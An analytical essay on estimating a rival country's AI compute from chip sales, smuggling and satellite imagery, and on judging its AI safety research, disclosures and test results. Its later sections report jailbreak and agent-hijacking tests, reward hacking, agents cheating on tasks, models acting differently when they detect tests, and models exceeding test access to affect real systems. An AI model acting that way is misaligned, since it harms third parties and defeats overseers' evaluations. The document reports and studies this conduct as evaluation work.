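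### From chips to operations

Analysts calculate the size of a training run from four numbers:

training operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and in a cluster of thousands some are usually broken. Take 20,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about what Nvidia's H100 chip from 2022 can do. At 40% utilisation for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), they perform

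20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

A foreign analyst will know none of these numbers exactly. The table holds the peak speed and the 90 days fixed and varies the other two.

| Chips | 25% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 20,000 | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 40,000 | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |

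All of these entries rest on reasonable assumptions, yet the largest is eight times the smallest. If the run could also have lasted anywhere from 60 to 120 days, the range widens to a factor of 16, from 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 2.1 × 10²⁶, so the analyst can't tell whether the model passed the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's order.

Even a chip's peak speed is ambiguous. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit ones, so careful estimates of the same run can differ by a factor of two. To compare different chips, analysts use the "H100-equivalent", which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100. This measure covers only peak speed, and Chinese chips probably fall further short of their peak in practice than H100s do, since Epoch AI finds their software unstable and badly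 documented.

### Chips that China makes

Most estimates of a country's total computing power start with chip sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes a database that draws on earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage. Nvidia publishes enough for this method to work fairly well. Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, has no outside shareholders to report to, so analysts estimate its output from the supply that limits it most, currently the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need in large amounts. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei's chips would then provide 1 / (11 × 9), or about 1%, of the computing power of Nvidia's.

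Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose figures the Hudson Institute cites, puts it at 1–2% of American production. The two estimates may well be compatible, because American production also includes chips from Nvidia's competitors, such as Google.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have brought some in. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most thorough public estimate of the number smuggled, calculates it twice, from opposite ends of the trade.

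The team estimated smuggling from the export end by listing every public allegation from 2024 and 2025. The cases range from a college student with six chips to employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom American prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth. The allegations total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The team lowered this figure to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It made a second estimate from the Chinese end by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so journalists can find sellers and interview them.

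| Estimate of chips smuggled through 2025 | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| From diversion abroad | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From resale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. If investigators have found 80% of the smuggling, the true flow is only a quarter larger than the known cases, but if they have found 10%, it is ten times as large. Epoch's central guess of about 25% is based on research on tax evasion, which may not resemble chip smuggling. Two companies, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, also account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in the known cases. The Megaspeed figure is inferred from the difference between the at least 136,000 Nvidia chips the company imported and the roughly 86,000 Nvidia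 counted at its sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China, but Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none are.

Other estimates are lower. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it called the data patchy. Epoch converts the CNAS estimate for 2024 to 103,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 13,000 to 599,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 through 2025. All these ranges overlap, but the estimates don't independently confirm each other, because ChinaTalk's started from the CNAS figure and Epoch's resale model copies much of the CNAS method.

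Customs records are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' records of the same trade often differ for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six. If the missing $3.2 billion bought as much computing power per dollar as the Supermicro servers, it would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

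None of these figures include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Renting them was generally legal in April 2026, but the US government has since tightened the rules. A count of the chips inside China therefore understates what Chinese laboratories could use, and the most ambitious laboratories are probably the most likely to have rented abroad.

### China's share

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 15%. *Compute Forecast* (Europe 2031) and *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) both take their figures from Epoch's work, so all four rows of this table come from the same source.

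| Source | What it measures | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading AI chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled ones | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI | Computing power since 2022, by the country where the chips ended up | About 10% |
| Europe 2031 | Chips that Chinese companies own, by the electricity they use | About 11% |
| Tao | An older Epoch estimate | About 15% |

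Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips equals about 3% of the world's stock, so adding them to the lowest estimate of China's share brings it above 8%. Epoch added them to its ownership data on 30 April 2026. Measuring in gigawatts raises China's share further, because Chinese chips use more electricity for each operation.

Tao reports that China's official total reached 788 exaflops by June 2025, equivalent to about 790,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, and that the research firm IDC projected 1,037 exaflops by the end of that year. Epoch's numbers imply the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s for chips that China made or bought legally, so the official total isn't obviously inflated. The two totals may agree partly by chance, since they may not cover the same chips. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat data on verified Chinese systems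 as a lower bound and leave China out of their chart of planned clusters because they lack information.

These totals also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped enough of Google's processors to equal 2 million H100s, about as much computing power as China's entire stock at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips.

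A country's total computing power also overstates the size of a national AI project. Leading AI laboratories probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and the rest runs ordinary services. Analysts have to look at particular data centers to learn what one laboratory could train.

### What satellite images show

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to identify the parts of a data centre in satellite images, which need a resolution of about 50 centimetres. The main hall is usually the largest building, with a flat, pale roof. Substations are open grey lots full of steel frames and transformers. Gas turbines have round exhaust stacks, and backup generators look like rows of plain boxes beside the hall. Cooling towers are the most distinctive, because each has a row of fans several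 feet across.

Floor area alone is a poor guide to computing power, and a huge building with only loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Cooling is more useful, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the site has to remove. Epoch AI, whose data centre project the study builds on, counts the cooling units, assumes a typical capacity for each type, and uses the total to estimate the site's power. Dividing the power available for computing by the power each chip needs then gives the number of chips.

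The study applies this to Colossus, the data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch's method gives a range of 200 to 500 megawatts based on the cooling equipment, and the published figure is 300. The site's own numbers (300 megawatts and 200,000 chips) imply 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so the cooling estimate is equivalent to between 133,000 and 333,000 chips. Part of the error comes from details that cameras can't capture, such as fan speed.

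The substations gave a narrower estimate. The local utility had published a map showing one substation of 8 megawatts and a planned one of 150. A third in the images was about the size of the second, which suggested another 150 megawatts. The utility's May 2025 announcement supports this estimate, with 150 megawatts already in use and another 150 due that autumn. But this method worked only because a public utility had labelled its equipment, and an analyst can't count on that in China.

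Images are better at checking claims about construction. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. A picture from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and it seems the steel was not nearly finished until August. The company first promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, then postponed the first phase to December 2026. A government that believed every such announcement would overestimate its rivals' computing power.

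The study's author helped annotate Epoch's images, and the power of Colossus was already public, so the study demonstrates the method more than it tests it. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that images reveal little about the number or type of chips or the power they use. They are right about the type, but a power estimate whose upper bound is two and a half times its lower bound is still enough to tell a giant training site from an ordinary data centre.

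### A Chinese data centre

Unlike the Memphis and Ajman cases, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how well the method works in China, at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. In November 2026 it estimated the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with 170 megawatts of power for computing. According to Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI*, that is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

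Epoch checked each building separately. In March 2026 Building 4 had its cooling towers, but a crane still stood above it and there was no water vapour over the towers. By May the crane had gone and there were cars outside. The moving fans also left coloured smears in the image, because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. Epoch concluded that the building was running. It also ruled out AI work in the site's North Zone, which lacks the necessary cooling.

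The estimate of the number of chips relies on much weaker evidence. Epoch estimates that the site uses two older types of Huawei chip, and it multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, a reported occupancy rate for the whole district. It dates the opening of Building 2 by taking a local government notice about a completion filing and adding three months for installing servers. Such notices, like tenders for equipment, can give dates and quantities that pictures don't show, but they describe what officials approved or planned to buy, not necessarily what was installed.

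Mistaking the type of chip can distort an estimate more than misjudging the power. The site now has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Epoch projects only about 270 for Building 6, due in 2028, because it should use newer chips that do less 8-bit computing per watt. An analyst who estimated the building's power from its cooling towers and applied the current ratio would overestimate its compute by about three-quarters.

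Satellite images can't show who is using a data center either. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers a larger site in the same region, with 123,000 H100-equivalents, and says only that its chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance. Images also can't show whether chips are training models or answering users' questions, since the two uses would look much the same from orbit. In September, TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to answer users' questions, and has no current plans to train models on them.

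In China, the method works reasonably well for watching a known site grow. Epoch knew about Horinger from the start because construction began with an official ceremony.

### From compute to capability

Even a perfect count of a rival's chips would not show how good the resulting model is. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave unusually direct evidence of this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

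A company's accounts are a poor guide to the size of a single training run. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million hours of H100 time at 40% utilisation. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of the quarter's spending. The rest goes on serving customers, experiments and other models, in proportions that outsiders have to guess.

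Vladimir Nesov, one of those who guessed too high, explained why on an internet forum the next day. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, he said he had assumed that Anthropic trained some of its Opus models on the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, and lowered the figure to 25,000. He had probably been wrong about the precision of the arithmetic, the size of the models and how fully the chips were used. Anthropic is an American company whose prices and products anyone can study, so estimates for a secretive Chinese laboratory are unlikely to be better.

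Training methods also improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, if a laboratory uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations and its methods are a year ahead of its rival's, the rival would need about 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations to match its model. If the laboratory's methods are a year behind, the rival would need only 10²⁵. An analyst who doesn't know which is the case has an estimate of effective compute that spans a factor of 36, before accounting for uncertainty about chips.

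Epoch estimates that the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If both countries put the same share of their compute into one model, a 13-month Chinese lead in methods would cancel the American advantage.

That arithmetic depends heavily on the sixfold figure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. At that rate, China would need a lead of about three years to make up for its disadvantage in chips. But their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, and they left out the later stages of training and everything that laboratories keep secret, so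 the yearly gain for frontier models is probably closer to sixfold than to twofold.

A full year's lead is also hard to keep, because researchers publish and change jobs, and developers copy each other's models. A more realistic danger is a sudden jump that outsiders don't notice. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models predict text after the first stage of training. The models' error has been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Outsiders learned this only in November, when OpenAI chose to publish the data. If a Chinese laboratory had made the same jump and said nothing, a count of its chips would not have revealed it.

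Training after that first stage matters too. IT之家, citing Kaplan's article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were equally good at predicting text, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while GPT-4o scored 127. The difference came from further training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

Compute is still a partial guide to capability. Suppose methods improve sixfold a year and the supply of computing power grows 2.5-fold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. A country with a seventh of its rival's chips and equally good methods should then be about nine months behind, which is not far from the three to seven months that tests of public models suggest. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, says that compute remains an important foundation for AI research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于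 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Better methods come partly from experiments, which also need chips. A chip count is therefore a better guide to how fast a country can progress over several years than to what its best model can do today.

### Looking for an undeclared project

A government may also want to know whether a rival is building something it hasn't announced. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five methods a state can use without its rival's permission. A state can use satellites to look for cooling equipment and heat. Data on the electricity grid can reveal a large load that doesn't come from any known factory. Economists have similarly compared China's electricity use with its reported growth. Customs records and bank records can both show unusual purchases of chips. The fifth method is using whistleblowers, who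 may be the only people able to say what a project is for.

Wasil and colleagues think these methods could plausibly detect large AI infrastructure and unusual patterns in energy use, imports and payments. They are less hopeful about detecting small violations, and they warn that estimates based on electricity use are coarse.

The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious about satellites, saying they are poorly suited to finding undiscovered data centres because the buildings can look like any other industrial site. Heat sensors might help, but the study leaves that question to future research. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can record heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres. A search would probably begin with a tip, a shipping record or an anomaly in the power grid, and analysts would then use satellites to check the location.

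Large training runs become harder to find every year because better methods need less computing power. Performing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation takes about 32,000 H100-equivalents. At the Horinger site's present ratio of power to chips, they would need 67 megawatts. The Federation's guide is meant for sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. If efficiency improves sixfold in a year, the same result will then need about 11 megawatts, and many ordinary data centres are that size.

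Within a day, commenters were arguing about what Kaplan's figures meant for monitoring compute. backslashN called them very bad news for international agreements that rely on it, and another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than one such plan had assumed. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and guessed that matching Anthropic's Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ operations with the latest methods. He is probably right that the problem hasn't arrived yet, but a fixed threshold will miss more each year. Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for regulating large developers' models to 10²⁵, according to IT之家. An intelligence agency would have to keep lowering its own threshold too, and would have many more sites to check each time.

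An undeclared project could also run in a declared building. All of Horinger's chips working together at 40% utilisation could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. Epoch's pictures would show the fans turning, but they also turn when the site serves ordinary customers. Wasil and colleagues turn to inspections to find out what happens inside a known data centre. Inspections would probably also need chips that log their own activity, and both require the other country's consent.

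## Judging the state of safety research and safeguards

Chips and test scores help a government estimate how powerful a rival's AI is, but not whether the rival's developers can control it. To judge that, analysts rely on published safety research, companies' disclosures about their precautions, and the behaviour of models under test. Commentators often conflate these sources. For example, a newspaper may cite the growing number of Chinese safety papers as a sign that Chinese models are getting safer, although the research groups are mostly at universities and companies build the models.

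An outside government can read nearly all safety research. It learns about company practice only from what the companies publish and from occasional leaks. It can observe how any model it can run behaves, but only in situations its testers thought to set up.

### Counting papers

The standard count of Chinese safety research comes from Brian Tse's group, Concordia AI. Its 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, found nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, a substantial portion of them by 11 groups. The newest edition came out in July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025.

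That is a rise of nearly 60% in ten months, but monthly counts vary by chance. If papers appeared at random and the underlying rate hadn't changed, two months would differ by this much about 3% of the time, and more often if authors rush to meet conference deadlines. Given the 2024 average, a real increase is very likely. Safety's share of Chinese AI research would be a better guide to priorities, but it is harder to say whether that has grown, because Chinese AI research as a whole has also been growing.

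Chinese safety research covers much the same topics as Western research. In 2024 these included making models forget dangerous knowledge, the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and tests for power-seeking. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* lists papers on safer protein-design models and on measuring the risk that AI agents copy themselves. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* adds agent security and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Papers on "superalignment", or keeping control of systems more capable than people, also appeared in early 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). These papers are modest evidence that some Chinese scientists think such systems are possible, since few people would work on controlling something they considered a fantasy.

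China has few independent safety organisations. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argues that the main obstacle is money, though a foreign analyst could easily put the lack of organisations down to indifference. One or two of the 539 Chinese billionaires counted by Forbes could finance a whole field, but the 2016 Charity Law puts charities under Party leadership and government supervision, which makes it difficult to fund an independent group even when a donor is willing. Graduates who worry about AI risk are also expected to get a "real" job eventually.

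This explains the behaviour of the graduates and donors better than that of the state, because Beijing wrote the charity rules and could pay for the research itself. If it continues to leave safety researchers short of money while it subsidises AI adoption, that is some evidence of its priorities.

Even a perfect count of safety papers would measure effort rather than success, since a problem can attract more papers because nobody can solve it. One example is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same three targets for points instead of finishing the race. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that ten years later Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on rewarding coding agents reliably.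 The team concluded that developers cannot patch reward hacking away, because it follows from training hard towards an imperfect objective. The paper is a real contribution and would raise any count of safety research, even though the problem remains unsolved.

Published safety research can also help companies in other countries. If a laboratory in Beijing found a reliable way to stop reward hacking and published it, American companies could use it within weeks. So how much research each country produces matters less than which companies apply it. Analysts can sometimes check this by looking for methods developed at universities in the technical reports that companies publish with their models.

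### What companies disclose

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework that names dangerous capabilities and promises stronger safeguards for models that have them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of what such a framework can produce. Its chapter on misalignment builds an argument from eight claims, starting with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities they hide. It then lists four ways the argument could be wrong, one of which is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. (The chapter also includes a review of the argument by Claude, the company's own model.)

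These frameworks are largely self-imposed, and companies revise them. The same report changes Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. The title of a 2026 Axios article, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, describes a wider trend.

Chinese companies made safety commitments too, around the start of 2025, but they publish much less about what they have done since. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review by the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The researchers looked for a specific safety result for a named model, such as how well it resisted attempts to get round its rules. They found one for 31 releases, and only nine of those results were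 available by launch. They found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, so the other 13 presumably had a disclosure too vague to count.

The 3.6% figure probably makes Chinese companies look worse than they are. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that the researchers didn't count a main model's test results for its other sizes and versions. A company that released a model in ten sizes and published tests of only the largest would therefore score 10%. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank safety, and it gave no comparable figure for American companies.

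It also found, more usefully, that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for dangerous abilities across hacking, biology and loss of control. The leading American companies have published safety reports for at least some of their major launches.

The missing results may still exist. DeepSeek's public account of its training methods describes safety evaluations and simulated attacks on its models, but gives no results that a reader could tie to a particular release. DeepSeek knows whether it ran a given test and what it found, so this is an ordinary secret that intelligence services could try to collect.

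Accidents are harder to learn about in China than in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed security incidents involving their agents in the summer of 2026, although no comprehensive federal rule required them to. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The best public source is the Chinese companies' technical papers. Those that Colville read describe agents that exploited network access their test environments allowed and sometimes crashed internal systems. None describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming an outsider's systems. Such incidents may not have happened, or the companies may have reported them only to the regulator.

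Zhipu (Z.ai) did try to be more open by publishing a list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, which it said were already public. The list later disappeared from its website, which now directs future findings to state vulnerability databases. The more likely explanation is that Chinese rules limit how companies disclose such flaws, but an analyst who saw only that the list was missing might conclude that Zhipu had stopped caring.

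Letting outsiders examine a company's internal systems is a stronger sign of good practice than publishing a policy. In early 2026 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot study of the danger from agents used inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). No Chinese company took part, but even a careful one might well hesitate to show its internal systems to an American organisation.

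### Grading the companies

The best-known ranking is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios. They relied mostly on public policies, research and disclosures, plus a survey the institute sent to the companies. As a group, the companies did worst on existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity as a whole.

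The three companies that failed were xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France, which came last. The institute concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem rather than a regional one. This is a fair reading of the grades, which are weak evidence that American AI is safe and Chinese AI isn't.

But the grades partly reflect whether a company completed the survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't, and three of those four failed, while none of the five companies that completed it did. If the three failing grades had been assigned at random among the nine companies, the chance of all three going to companies that didn't respond would be about one in twenty. Careless companies may be less likely to fill in surveys, or reviewers may mark a company down when they have no answers to read. Both are probably true, and readers can't tell from the index how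 much each contributes.

The problem is worse for Chinese companies. In an earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute gave both Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades, but cautioned that it was scoring companies on norms such as self-governance and information-sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. Zhipu has since completed the survey and no longer has a failing grade. It may have become more careful, or it may only have explained its practices better to foreigners.

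The institute marks companies down for silence, which makes sense because it wants to pressure them to behave better. An intelligence analyst has a different purpose, and will find the underlying indicators (such as whether a company tests for dangerous abilities and whether outsiders have checked) more useful than the grade. The reviewers also consider other subjects. In 2026, for instance, they criticised Anthropic's military work, which is a serious matter but has little bearing on whether the company can control its models.

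### China's safety institutes

In February 2025 Chinese institutions launched what they called China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development first and sounds less like an organisation (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Chinese name describes it better, because it is a coalition of existing institutions. It represents China abroad, and its founders didn't set it up to test models.

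CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, runs rounds of AI safety assessments, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes it inviting companies to register, so a company with a dangerous model could presumably stay away. A working group chaired by Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, develops the standards. At its first meeting, in March 2026, he called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. One of his deputies comes from a research institute of the police ministry and another from the national computer emergency centre, so the group will probably spend much of its time on fraud and hacking.

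Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority, because it thought the risk unlikely in the near term. This is a more candid view of official priorities than most official texts give. It suggests that Chinese safeguards will concentrate on misuse for now, and that loss of control could become a higher priority if the think tank's forecast changes.

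### Moonshot removes its hacking lessons

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

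The method makes sense for an open-weight model, since anyone with the weights can train away its refusals. Restoring knowledge the model never learned is harder, because the attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

The removal reduced Moonshot's improvement over the previous model by only about a sixth in percentage points, or about a quarter on the odds scale that CAISI uses. Much of hacking is ordinary programming and patience, which a company can't remove without ruining its product.

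The decision is better evidence of Moonshot's priorities than a speech, because the company gave up points on a test where developers like to score well. The motive is less clear. In August Kimi K3 had bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, so Moonshot needed to repair its reputation. In late October Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered the decision in the same issue as new Chinese export controls on AI, and a company that wants to keep publishing its models' weights has reason to make them look harmless.

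The 90.5% figure also suggests that tests of the downloadable model may understate what Moonshot has built. Moonshot could hardly have known the figure without testing a version that had learned the missing material. Foreign testers can download the weaker version, but the Chinese state could presumably ask Moonshot for the stronger one.

### How models behave

Companies have less control over how their models behave in tests than over any other evidence about safety. Some tests measure safeguards against misuse, and others look for misconduct by the model itself.

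In its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI made openly malicious requests using a common "jailbreak", a trick for getting past a model's refusals. R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also tested resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads while it works, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow the hidden instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

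The 94% figure is more informative than the twelvefold ratio, because a ratio doesn't show the underlying rates. Twelve times as likely could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and someone deciding whether to ban the model from government offices would want to know which.

CAISI belongs to a department with an interest in the result, but others have found similar weaknesses. In July 2026 Britain's institute found that a user could get round DeepSeek's safeguards on hacking by just asking again, according to ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*. The Chinese think tank that ranked loss of control so low also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Concordia AI, which runs its own monitoring platform, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen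 severalfold. An American official who raised weak safeguards with Chinese experts would therefore be describing a problem they already know about.

Misconduct by the models themselves differs less clearly by country. In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tests include 25 scenarios that measure how often AI agents cheat on tasks. The table gives five of the results.

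| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All five come from American companies. The gap between Google's two models is 55 percentage points, larger than the gap between OpenAI's model and xAI's. A Chinese model that cheated in 20% of runs would cheat less than one Google model and more than the other, so asking whether Chinese models cheat more than American ones isn't useful without specifying which models. This isn't true of every test. On jailbreaks in 2025, the gap between DeepSeek and the American models was 86 points, far too large for the choice of model to explain.

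The averages also don't show how the cheating is spread across scenarios. If each scenario counts equally, a model could reach 8% by cheating every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or by cheating occasionally in all of them. The first pattern suggests a specific fault that developers could fix, so the second would worry a government more.

Britain's institute found that newer or more advanced models were no more likely to cheat, CyberScoop reports, and the researchers blamed the techniques that companies use in training. Analysts therefore can't estimate misconduct from the capability scores they already have. If they know only that a Chinese model is five months behind, they can infer almost nothing about how honest it is, so somebody has to test it.

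Tests can also reveal misconduct nobody was looking for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the British institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, as was their standard practice at the time, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

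The institute's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), describes a replay of the scenario with other models. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output more often stated that they were being tested. Anthropic may have fixed some of the problem, or the newer models may have attacked less because they detected a test. A foreign government that tests a Chinese model will face the same doubt whenever the result is good, though a bad result is easier to interpret.

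### What the developers don't know

Developers may not know how safe their own models are, so a government that learned everything they know might still be unable to judge. The best evidence of this comes from Anthropic, which has told outsiders more than most developers have.

In its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, which contains material missing from the public one. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but made no cuts, and METR changed none of the review's conclusions.

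METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

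A second METR team had far better access. From mid-August to late October, it interviewed staff and studied internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the team again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. After about eleven weeks with the data, its members still disagreed on some points.

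Anthropic has also been wrong about its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which its models might have reached the internet by mistake. The search found three cases of a model gaining unauthorised access to real outside systems, which the company announced on 30 July. In August, staff found a fourth case, from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of which needed a closer look, and found nothing else as serious.

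Nobody at Anthropic knew about the January incident that June, so a foreign spy with access to every file and every senior employee could have reported it only by happening to open the right transcript. More searching could at least have uncovered that incident. Whether a training method will still produce obedient models when they are much more capable is a mystery in the sense used earlier, because no file contains the answer.

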